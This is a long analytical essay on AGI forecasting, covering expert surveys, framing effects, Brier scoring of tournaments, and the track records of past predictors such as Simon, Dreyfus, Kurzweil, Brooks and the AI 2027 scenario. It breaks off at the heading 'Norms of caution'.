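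Over eight years, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved 19 years closer. If researchers were using all the evidence they had, their next revision should be about as likely to move the date later as earlier, because anyone who expects to move a forecast in a particular direction should move it now. Three moves in the same direction suggest that researchers have been slow to catch up with events, although one of the moves was only a year. Part of the 13-year jump between 2022 and 2023 could also come from asking different people, because AI Impacts drew the 2022 sample from two conferences and the 2023 sample from six conferences and journals.

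The 2024 answers were already old when they were published. By spring 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was more than 20 times what it had been when the researchers replied, and nobody knows how they would answer now.

The low response rate is harder to deal with. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a summary by the head of AI Impacts, objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts had checked for this as far as it could, and most of the groups it could identify had responded at similar rates. But it can't compare the opinions of people who answered with those of people who didn't. With a 10 per cent response rate, the missing answers could change the result a good deal. If those who answered give an average chance of 50 per cent by some date, and the other nine-tenths would have said 30 per cent, the average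 for everyone invited is 32 per cent.

The 2024 sample probably also contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less in these venues than they used to. Their researchers know more about unreleased models but have more reason to be optimistic.

### Every task or every occupation

In the 2023 round, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every occupation by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the second date shouldn't be later than the first. The 69-year gap is a framing effect, a difference in answers caused by the wording or presentation of a question.

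Different researchers answered the two questions, so no one necessarily held both views. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and two large random groups are very unlikely to differ this much in their actual opinions.

AI Impacts asked when machines *could* replace everybody, and told respondents to ignore adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods that the research organisation RAND published in April 2026, therefore does not explain the gap well when it says that full automation also requires companies to put the machines to use.

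A better explanation may be that "every task" is abstract, while "every occupation" makes people think of plumbers and surgeons. The researchers who answered about occupations had also first given dates for several particular jobs. Having just thought about the hardest parts of surgery, they may have based their whole forecast on one difficult step, as Gwern says pessimists do. Alternatively, they may have been the only ones who had thought about the question properly. The survey doesn't show which group gave the better answer, and AI Impacts says the reason for the gap is unclear.

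RAND's review finds that how a question is asked can move the forecast date by 10 to 15 years, even when the goal stays the same. For instance, AI Impacts asks some people for the year when the chance of reaching the goal will be 50 per cent, and others for the chance of reaching it within a given number of years. Both answers are points on the same probability curve, but people who are given the number of years tend to forecast later dates.

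Not every question is this sensitive to wording. AI Impacts asked about human extinction or something similarly bad in four ways, and according to its *FAQ*, three versions had a median of 5 per cent in 2023 and the other had 10. This consistency doesn't show that 5 per cent is right, since people may choose 5 when they mean "small, but not zero".

A headline that AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2042 leaves out a second answer from the same survey, 2098. The gap between the two dates has narrowed from about 104 years in 2022 to 56, but it is still much larger than the five-year change that made the news.

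### Whether, as well as when

Researchers answer all these questions with a date, so their answers don't show whether they expect language models to reach the goal or to be replaced by a new invention.

For a report published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, asked a question closer to whether AI is on a path to its goal. It surveyed 475 people, most of them in universities, about whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Seventy-six per cent thought this unlikely or very unlikely, a figure that *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) repeats.

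This survey result is probably the most quoted evidence that AI is on the wrong path. It deserves some weight because the respondents know the field and the majority was large. But "scaling up" could mean only making the same kind of model bigger, or it could include the improvements developers add every year. Someone who thought that size alone would fail but that better training for reasoning would succeed could have answered "unlikely" and still believed that AI is on the right path.

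The words "unlikely" and "very unlikely" also don't show how sure people were. If 76 per cent of the respondents put the chance of success at 20 per cent and the rest put it at 70 per cent, the average would be 32 per cent.

The survey question didn't specify a date, so the answer can't support a claim that AGI is far away. Someone can think that scaling will fail and that its replacement will arrive in three years. Voss's article, published in October 2026, still uses the result alongside arguments for a later AGI date. The survey was at least 19 months old when the article came out, and in that time AI had finished FrontierMath's hardest tier.

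AAAI doesn't seem to have asked the question again. The nearest thing to a repeat is a survey by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, gives the results:

| When will AGI exist? | Share | What does AGI need? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| It already does | 22.3% | A fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
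| Within two years | 24.3% | Current methods may be enough | 26.2% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | Current methods are enough | 19.4% |
| Never | 3.9% | | |

The rest gave later dates or other answers. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual work, including work it wasn't trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person.

The difference between 76 and 52 per cent doesn't establish that doubt about current methods has fallen, because the two surveys used different questions and Cybernews accepted people who had only contributed to a preprint. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and this one probably wasn't random.

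The Cybernews answers are more useful for comparing the two kinds of question, because the same people answered both. The percentages correspond to 68 people who thought AGI had arrived or would arrive within five years, and 54 who thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. That makes 122 answers from 103 people, so at least 19 people gave both. Some of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon, and others may think it has already happened.

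### Scoring a forecast

Some expert forecasts can already be checked against events. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the researchers' median dates included 2024 for translating languages about as well as an untrained bilingual person, 2026 for writing a good high-school essay, and 2027 for driving a lorry. Language models could write the essay by 2023, three years early, and machine translation reached the forecast level more or less on time. Driverless lorries had begun regular runs in Texas by 2025, but they were still far from able to do every lorry driver's job, so the 2027 date will almost certainly prove too early. The 2023 round added more predictions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a website that processes payments, from scratch and without help.

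A median date is easy to compare with the facts but hard to grade, because a good forecaster's medians should be too early about half the time. The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons. Superforecasters are people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to change one another's minds, mostly without success.

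One forecast was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. For 2025, the superforecasters put the chance at 2.3 per cent and the specialists put it at 8.6 per cent. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. The Olympiad's markers graded DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI arranged its own grading.

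| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Score if AI had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 0.001 |
| Specialists | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.007 |
| Somebody who always says 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both groups did much worse than the person who knows nothing. If AI had failed, they would have done much better, and the superforecasters would have had the best score, so one question can't show whether a forecaster is any good. Events with a 2.3 per cent chance happen about once in 43 times, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would sometimes score 0.95.

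Judging a forecaster's calibration takes many questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 events a 10 per cent chance each, and four happen instead of the expected two. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would see four or more happen about 13 per cent of the time, even if the events were independent.

Forecasting questions about AI are rarely independent of each other. One forecasting tournament had four questions on AI tests that had come due by 2025. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7 per cent, and specialists had given them 24.6 per cent. If the four results were independent, surprises as large as the superforecasters' would occur together less than once in 10,000 tries. But all four results were higher because language models improved faster than people expected in 2023 and 2024, so it is fairer to say that the superforecasters made one large error than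 four separate ones.

In other fields, both groups overestimated progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected more capacity for removing carbon dioxide from the air than anyone had built. So these forecasters didn't generally underestimate technology, and nobody could have corrected their AI forecasts by making every forecast more optimistic. Across all the questions whose outcomes were known, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate.

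### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers new questions every few months. In spring 2026 its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also asked when this would happen, assuming it happens before 2100. The median answer was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

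It is easy to overlook that the 2050 date assumes AGI arrives before 2100. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80 per cent, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 per cent. (Multiplying two medians is a rough method, but close enough here.) Without that assumption, the date by which the experts give AGI an even chance of arriving must be later than 2050.

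In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AGI a 21 per cent chance by 2050, 50 per cent by 2081 and 75 per cent by 2100. Assuming it arrives before 2100, their median date is the year in which the chance reaches 37.5 per cent, half of 75. A straight line between the first two figures puts that at about 2068. Four years later, the equivalent median was 2047. Some of the difference may come from the definitions, since the tournament's question depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed.

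Choosing a different group of experts changes the date again. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders and thinkers in AI safety gave a median date of 2033. They probably follow AI more closely than most of the researchers AI Impacts surveys, but many chose their careers because they thought AGI might come soon. An outsider can't tell how much each of these facts affects the date.

According to Portfolio, ordinary Americans predicted less progress than the panel's experts on 71 per cent of its forecasts. The median expert thought that generative AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10 per cent. The panel's experts expect much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert has substantially underestimated progress. If so, the public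 usually underestimated it by even more on those questions. But benchmark results are weak evidence of how many working hours AI will assist with, since adoption has been slower than progress on tests.

### What a good score is worth

The specialists' more accurate forecasts of AI test scores are a slight reason to trust them about AGI too. Predicting next year's scores correctly requires some understanding of how fast models are improving, which also bears on the further future. But people who disagree completely about AGI can still agree about next year's scores.

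Take someone who thinks it equally likely that the present approach will reach AGI and that it won't. If it will, suppose the chance of a gold medal by 2025 was 25 per cent. If it won't, suppose the chance was 20 per cent, since a method can become very good at mathematics and still stop short of AGI. When the medal comes, the probability that the approach will reach AGI should rise from 50 per cent to

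0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.20) = 56 per cent.

The medal greatly surprised the forecasters and made their scores much worse, but it hardly affects the claim that the technology is on a path to the stated goal. Even the specialist who was least surprised may have been right only about mathematics, and wrong about all the later steps toward that goal.

A much better test could be whether, by 2029, a model keeps getting better at an office job for six months without further training. Suppose this has a 60 per cent chance of happening if the present approach will reach AGI, but only 15 per cent if it won't. A success would then raise the probability that the approach will reach AGI from 50 to 80 per cent. Such a forecast is more useful than a dozen about benchmarks that both sides expect AI to solve.

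In the tournament, participants who thought a catastrophe this century was fairly likely were as accurate on the short-range questions as those who thought it very unlikely. Their scores therefore don't help in choosing between the two views.

Forecasters who make a prediction about 2050 will revise it many times before then, and people will remember the later versions. Unless researchers keep the original numbers, as AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute do, people will remember only the long-range forecasts that came true.

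### Better ways of asking

Savage, Davis and colleagues reviewed the overconfidence of technology experts in a 2021 paper and proposed a remedy. Technical experts would first make a forecast. People who know about policy, markets and how technologies spread would then join them, and each group would revise its judgement in light of the other's. The idea is that an engineer knows why a battery might improve but may not think of a change in subsidies. In a pilot study, forecasters briefed on such outside factors gave wider ranges than those who weren't.

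Wider ranges are a good sign when experts' ranges are usually too narrow, but a range can be too wide to be useful. To test whether the procedure makes forecasts more accurate, researchers have to wait for the outcomes.

The Delphi method, which is older, has experts answer the same questions in several rounds. After each round, the organisers show them a summary of the group's answers, usually without names, and let them revise their own. Leaving out names keeps a famous professor from dominating the discussion. But seeing the summary can also pull experts towards the middle just because others are there, so agreement in the last round is weaker evidence than the same agreement in the first.

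*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used three rounds of this kind with 272 experts in late 2025. It covered harm rather than AGI dates, but its paired forecasts would suit path questions. The experts made each forecast twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies take practical precautions. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years. With precautions, the number fell to five. The comparison shows how much difference the experts thought precautions would make, which a single probability would have hidden.

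RAND's review recommends the same thing for AGI. It says that a 20 per cent chance of some event is of little use to a government unless it also knows whether its own actions would change that probability. The review also recommends that people agree in advance on events that would make them change their plans, such as AI becoming able to complete software projects of several weeks without help. Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the review, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it.

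In its review, RAND is most confident about the direction of change. Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and RAND treats this as a stronger signal because it considers the methods independent. They are less independent than RAND suggests, because the people who answer surveys, bet in markets and build the models all saw the same chatbots arrive in 2022 and 2023, and they read one another's forecasts.

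RAND also says that the field has too few settled forecasts to judge anyone's calibration, and that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and have the same data often reach very different conclusions about AGI. It would rather have forecasters find out whether they disagree about facts, theories or values than average their answers. For a claim that a technology is on a path to AGI, this could mean asking each expert how likely AGI is by 2040 if nobody invents a fundamentally new method, and separately how likely such an invention is by then. Two experts who both put the overall chance of AGI by 2040 at 50 per cent might answer these questions very differently.

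## Public predictions about AI, confident and cautious

People answer surveys because a researcher asks them to, but the best-known AI predictions mostly come from people who chose to speak up in lectures, books and interviews. Sceptics and optimists both like to retell the other side's mistakes. A fair way to judge either side's predictions is to check exactly what the person said, when it was supposed to happen, and what happened.

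In 1955 four scientists proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, the meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. They wrote that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems", which included getting machines to use language and form concepts. That was optimistic, but it wasn't a forecast of AGI. Stuart Armstrong, who has collected predictions about AI, overstated it in a talk, where he said the scientists were "basically predicting AGI or near-AGI" from a few months' work, according to a transcript.

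### Simon and Newell's ten years

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture that he had written with Allen Newell, another founder of AI research. It made four predictions for the next ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints all four, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the full wording of the last.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
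| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for 60 years, but a person had thought of it |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Depends on the critics |
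| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Some influential theories did, but most didn't |

Only the chess prediction has a clear test, and it took 40 years to come true instead of ten. In an email exchange a year after Deep Blue's win, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He was right that a computer could beat the champion, which many people had doubted, but anyone who had planned for it to happen by 1967 would have waited another 30 years.

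Simon and Newell were also mostly wrong about how the goal would be reached. They based their forecasts on programs that used rules of thumb to pick out a few promising possibilities, as they thought people do. Deep Blue used rules of thumb too, but it won largely through speed, examining about 200 million positions a second. Its win therefore shows that their goal was possible, but not that their approach was on a path to it.

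Simon's boldest claim in the lecture was that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He gave no date, so nobody can say when that period ends. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at the time that it was irresponsible to say that machines "think", "learn" and "create" without explaining what the words meant for a machine.

In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In 1985 they could do very little of it, so this prediction was wrong.

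### A disputed quotation and an unwise piece of advice

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. This is the most extreme prediction usually attributed to a leading AI researcher, but Minsky said afterwards that the magazine had misquoted him. A fair record of his views would rely instead on his 1967 book, in which he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. That prediction was also wrong, but its timescale was much longer.

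In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

By 2025 American hospitals were offering a record number of training places in radiology and still couldn't fill all their vacancies. AI programs had become good at many single tasks, such as spotting signs of a stroke, and hospitals had bought hundreds of them. But radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs, talk to other doctors and deal with unusual cases. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

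Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was riskier than his forecast. An American doctor needs about five years after medical school to qualify as a radiologist. If hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, they would have run out of newly qualified radiologists around 2021, when Hinton's five-year forecast ended and no machine was ready to replace them.

### Sceptics who announced a limit

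The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Two years later a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT beat him. When a newsletter printed the game beside that sentence, Dreyfus complained that it had misquoted him, because he had been stating a fact and not making a prediction. The sentence may well have been true of chess programs in 1965.

Papert rejected this defence because Dreyfus had also written that computers were near the limit of what they could do. He asked whether Greenblatt's program, which played respectable tournament chess, had passed that limit. If it hadn't, the limit was above the level of most human players, and researchers who hoped to match ordinary people weren't deluding themselves.

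By Papert's account, Dreyfus also made a more specific claim, that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play table tennis. Papert answered that engineers settle such questions by calculation. In the 1980s, Russell Andersson built a robot at Bell Laboratories that could play.

But Dreyfus would have won a bet against Simon and Newell. He expected the optimism of the 1960s to fade, and it did. In 1967 no computer was anywhere near the world chess championship, so Simon and Newell were wrong about the date, though Dreyfus was also wrong about the limit of what computers could do.

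Dreyfus's standard also made his position hard to refute. A reviewer of his later book on the limits of computers objected in The New York Review of Books that he seemed to want machines to be always at least as intelligent as people sometimes are. No person meets that standard, and a critic who applies it can call a mistake by any machine, however good, a fundamental failure.

The British mathematician James Lighthill was more careful in his 1973 report to the Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's AI research. He wrote that none of the field's discoveries had made the major impact its researchers had promised. He expected industrial automation and the study of the brain each to do well on its own, but general-purpose robots to disappoint.

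One of his main reasons was the combinatorial explosion, in which possibilities multiply with every step a program looks ahead. With Papert's figure of 30 legal moves in a typical chess position, looking six moves ahead means considering 30⁶, or about 730 million, sequences, and looking ten moves ahead means considering about 590 trillion. A program that works well on a small problem can therefore be useless on a slightly larger one.

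Lighthill's doubts about robots held up for decades. The combinatorial explosion he described was also a real problem, but it wasn't a permanent barrier, because researchers found ways to ignore nearly all the possibilities and later trained neural networks to estimate which ones were worth considering. His report led the government to cut funding at most British universities that worked on AI, so the slow progress that followed in Britain is poor evidence that he had judged the science correctly.

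### What LeCun and Marcus said, and when

LeCun's general argument that language models lack something essential has no deadline, so events can't easily settle it. He has also made claims that people can check. On a podcast in January 2022, he described an object lying on a table that somebody pushes. He said that no text explains that the object will move with the table, so even a far more powerful version of the language models of the day would never learn it from text. By spring 2023, GPT-4 was answering questions like this correctly. (LeCun's example was famous by then, so some text did explain it, but GPT-4 could deal with new variations as well.)

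In January 2025 LeCun said that within three to five years, nobody in their right mind would use the current kind of language model as the central part of an AI system. This is a bold prediction about the route, and anyone can check it in January 2030. Almost two years after he made it, the leading AI companies were still building their systems around language models.

Gary Marcus has published many more predictions, and they vary in how much they risked:

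- In March 2022 he wrote an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The title gives neither a measure nor a date. Test scores rose enormously afterwards, but models still made things up, so both sides could claim to have been right.
- In December 2022 he predicted that GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, would still invent facts and reason unreliably. He was right.
- In 2024 he predicted that the year would bring no GPT-5, or a disappointing one, and no reliable cure for invented facts. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and nobody had found a cure.
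- In 2022 he offered to bet $100,000 that AI would not pass three of five tests by the end of 2029. The tests were to follow the plot of a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and turn written proofs into a form that a computer can check.

The GPT-4 forecast was correct but safe, since every earlier language model had invented facts. A keen supporter of AI could have agreed with it and still expected GPT-4 to do well in professional exams, as it did. The forecast for 2024 was riskier, because many people expected GPT-5 that year. The five tests are the most useful, because people who expect AGI soon should expect AI to pass them by 2029 and Marcus does not, so the result will count against one side.

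In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They agreed on the list of tasks and arranged for judges, which few people who argue publicly about AI have done.

### A collection of 95 predictions

Anyone who picks a few famous cases can make optimists or sceptics look foolish. The story about Dreyfus and the chess program is one example, and sceptics had their own. Dreyfus twice told how a ten-year-old had beaten a program in 1960, and the *New Yorker* and other magazines repeated the story with delight. Papert pointed out that the program still had bugs when the child won, and much better programs existed by the time people were retelling the story.

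In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to avoid this problem by using a database of 257 predictions that two researchers had gathered from the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the middle of any range.

The predictions often differed by 50 years, but about a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. People have long joked that AI is always 20 years away, and a cynic would say that 20 years is close enough to attract funding but too distant for anyone to hold the forecaster to it.

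Carelessness could explain why the predicted date kept moving, but the pattern doesn't prove that forecasters were careless. If human-level AI needed a breakthrough with a 3.4 per cent chance of happening in any year, a sensible forecaster in 1960 would have given it even odds of arriving within 20 years, and so would a sensible forecaster in 1980 or 2000.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the life expectancy of 55 predictors, and only 12 had predicted a date within five years of their expected death.

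Armstrong and Sotala found that the fifteen predictions that had failed by 2012 had placed AI about as many years ahead as the predictions still open. This comparison is also weaker than it looks. No machine had reached human level by 2012, so every prediction that AI would arrive before then was bound to fail.

### The finding that was a spreadsheet error

The best-known result of the 2012 paper, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. Somebody had misread a column that recorded how each prediction was made. Predictions that relied on expert authority went into the "expert" group, and those that relied on something else, such as a model, went into the other. As a result, several people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks,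 were in both groups, and the "experts" included the journalist who wrote the *Life* article about Minsky.

Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title. He pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had made their data public.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by what the people did for a living:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
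|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ a good deal, but each is small. People who work on AGI are the most likely to expect it within 25 years. As with the AI safety leaders who gave a median date of 2033, this may be because of what they know, or because people who already expected AGI soon were more likely to choose the field. The table can't show which group is more accurate.

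Grace's group also removed duplicates, surveys and repeated predictions by the same person, leaving 65 predictions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares these public statements with surveys of similar people, which predicted dates roughly a decade later. People with something exciting to announce are more likely to announce it, and someone who thinks AI is a long way off may never mention it in public.

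The effect may be even larger for the early years of AI. All six pre-1980 public predictions in the cleaned data said AI would arrive in less than 30 years, and they help explain why people think the whole field was wildly optimistic. But a rarely quoted survey from the early 1970s questioned about ten times as many computer scientists, and most of them were right not to expect human-level AI by 2014.

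### Marking Ray Kurzweil

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, with long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years. He later reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 86 per cent as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong judged about half of a similar set to be true or nearly true.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results:

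| Verdict | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

Kurzweil did worst on virtual reality. He expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that people might not be able to tell whether somebody was in the room. He did better on software. For example, he foresaw useful speech recognition and translation, which arrived only shortly before the deadline.

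Kurzweil's mark for his predictions differed from the volunteers' partly because of how he had worded them. He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. He later defended this partly by counting each processor core as a separate computer, which few of the volunteers would have done.

A forecaster's score also depends on what counts as one prediction. Readers discussing the 2009 results in *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* noticed that Kurzweil had predicted "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The first statement was false and the second was true, so he scored 50 per cent on roads even though intelligent roads didn't exist. Splitting predictions can also lower a forecaster's score, because one wrong assumption about virtual reality can produce ten wrong statements.

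It is hard to say how good 24 per cent is, because many of the predictions were daring and nobody marked another futurist's list in the same way. Some of the true ones may have been harder than they look. In 1999, when Kurzweil predicted that China would become a powerful economic player, plenty of people thought its growth might collapse. One reader remembered reading the book at school when it came out and noting in the margins which predictions he believed. A few hundred copies marked like that would show how much better Kurzweil was at predicting than his readers.

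Two of his predictions show how a forecast can come true for reasons the forecaster didn't foresee. He had expected most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, to take place remotely by 2019. The volunteers marked both predictions as false, but a few months later a pandemic made them true for a while.

Kurzweil also predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997. Histories of AI almost always mention Simon's failed forecast about chess but often leave out Kurzweil's accurate one.

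### Brooks's scorecard

Forecasters can make these arguments easier to settle by dating their predictions and scoring them in public. On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He first scored them a year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks 2019), and has done so every January since. He predicted that some things would happen by a certain year, others no earlier than a certain year, and a few not in his lifetime.

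One of his forecasts was that a new "next big thing" in AI would follow deep learning between 2023 and 2027. He counted it as correct when chatbots became famous in 2023, but admitted he had thought the new technology might combine neural networks and symbolic methods, and it turned out to be language models. Language models are themselves a form of deep learning, so a strict marker might not count the forecast as correct.

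Brooks's most recent scorecard, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, has sections on what he nearly got wrong and what surprised him. Later that year he retired the long tables, explaining in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that few dated events were left and that many things had gone in directions nobody expected in 2018. A list of dated events can't be used to score a forecaster on events he never thought to list.

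Brooks will keep scoring his own predictions, including a newer set about the direction technology will take. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he expects that until 2036 the successful quantum computers will be those that imitate physical systems directly, for a few special kinds of problem, rather than those that run ordinary calculations on quantum hardware. This prediction is about the path, so it is more relevant than most to a dispute like the one over DARPA's companies. It will also be harder to score than a predicted date, because someone has to decide which quantum computers have succeeded.

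### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes, often month by month, how AI might become far more capable than people within a few years. It predicted, for example, that in mid-2025 the best AI agents would score 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, and 65 per cent on OSWorld, a test of using a computer. In August the top score on SWE-bench Verified was about 75 per cent, and it hadn't reached 85 by the end of the year. A model passed 65 per cent on OSWorld in November, a few months late.

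Early in 2026 the forecasters graded their predictions for 2025. They found that AI had advanced at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, averaged over everything they could measure, though they later revised that figure. They judged that most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule.

In *AI 2027*, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, that would take 35 months, until about March 2028. This is only a rough guide, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, and a delay in that would change everything after it.

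The title of AI 2027 makes the forecast sound more definite than it was. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, gave 2028 as his median date for AGI when the scenario came out, so slower progress in 2025 than the scenario described did not contradict his view. The scenario was one way things might go, and readers who treat it as a prediction for 2027 are judging a claim he didn't quite make.

A forecast that is too fast can still be more accurate than a cautious one. Actual progress was 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, so anyone who expected less than 30% of the predicted pace was further off than the scenario. Most of the people who called the scenario absurd in 2025 gave no numbers, so nobody can tell whether they did better.

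### Why caution can look like accuracy

Imagine four people who make the same statement about an invention every January for 20 years. It arrives during the twentieth.

| Statement | Times correct |
|---|---|
| "It won't come this year" | 19 out of 20 |
| "It won't come within five years" | 15 out of 20 |
| "It will come within five years" | 5 out of 20 |
| "It will come within 20 years" | 20 out of 20 |

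None of the four people knows anything about the invention, since they say the same thing whatever happens. The first has an excellent record but would have told an investor to stay away in the year the invention arrived. The third is wrong for 15 years and right for the last five. Their scores depend almost entirely on the length of the period each person chose.

Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions need the same care. If an event has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, a forecaster who says that it won't happen in the next three years will be right 86 per cent of the time. Over ten years that falls to 60 per cent, and over 30 years to 21 per cent. In 2018 Brooks wrote that a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would come no earlier than 2048. If he proves right, he will deserve far more credit than he would have for predicting "no earlier than 2021". But either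 prediction would be wrong only if the robot arrived before the stated year, so both would still be right if it never arrived.

Optimists and sceptics could be compared fairly if they answered the same question at the same time. For example, both could estimate how likely it is that an AI will do a particular job within five years. A sceptic who says 5 per cent and an optimist who says 60 would both risk a poor score, and their scores would be comparable.

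## Why experts often decline to say

Many experts on AI won't give any figure in public, so their views can't be scored as a sceptic's 5 per cent or an optimist's 60 can. Some have no view. Others are reticent, meaning that they hold a judgement, or could form one, but prefer not to state it. Outsiders can't easily tell the two groups apart. The difference matters because an expert who has studied a question and can't answer it is evidence that the question is hard, while one who privately thinks AGI is likely and keeps quiet has evidence that listeners would want.

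### They may not know

A researcher asked whether AI is on a path to AGI can fairly ask which definition of AGI the questioner means. Most researchers also know only part of the answer. A chip designer can estimate how much computing a dollar will buy in 2030, and an economist can estimate how long companies take to adopt new tools, but neither can say whether language models will learn from experience.

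AI companies also keep some of the relevant facts private. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists the data needed to judge whether AI could greatly speed up its own development, including how companies divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems. Much of this information exists only inside the companies.

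Ignorance doesn't explain why experts decline to answer, because they could still give a vague answer. Weather forecasters don't know whether it will rain tomorrow, but they still give a probability, such as 40 per cent. An expert who finds AGI undefined can pick a definition and answer for that. Specialists can also pool what they know, as in the paper by Chan and colleagues, whose 22 authors include computer scientists, economists and a philosopher.

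On the other hand, a number someone makes up on the spot is worth very little. AI researchers' median date for full automation differed by 69 years depending on how the question was worded, which suggests that many of them had no settled view to withhold and would have done better to answer "I don't know."

### Norms of caution

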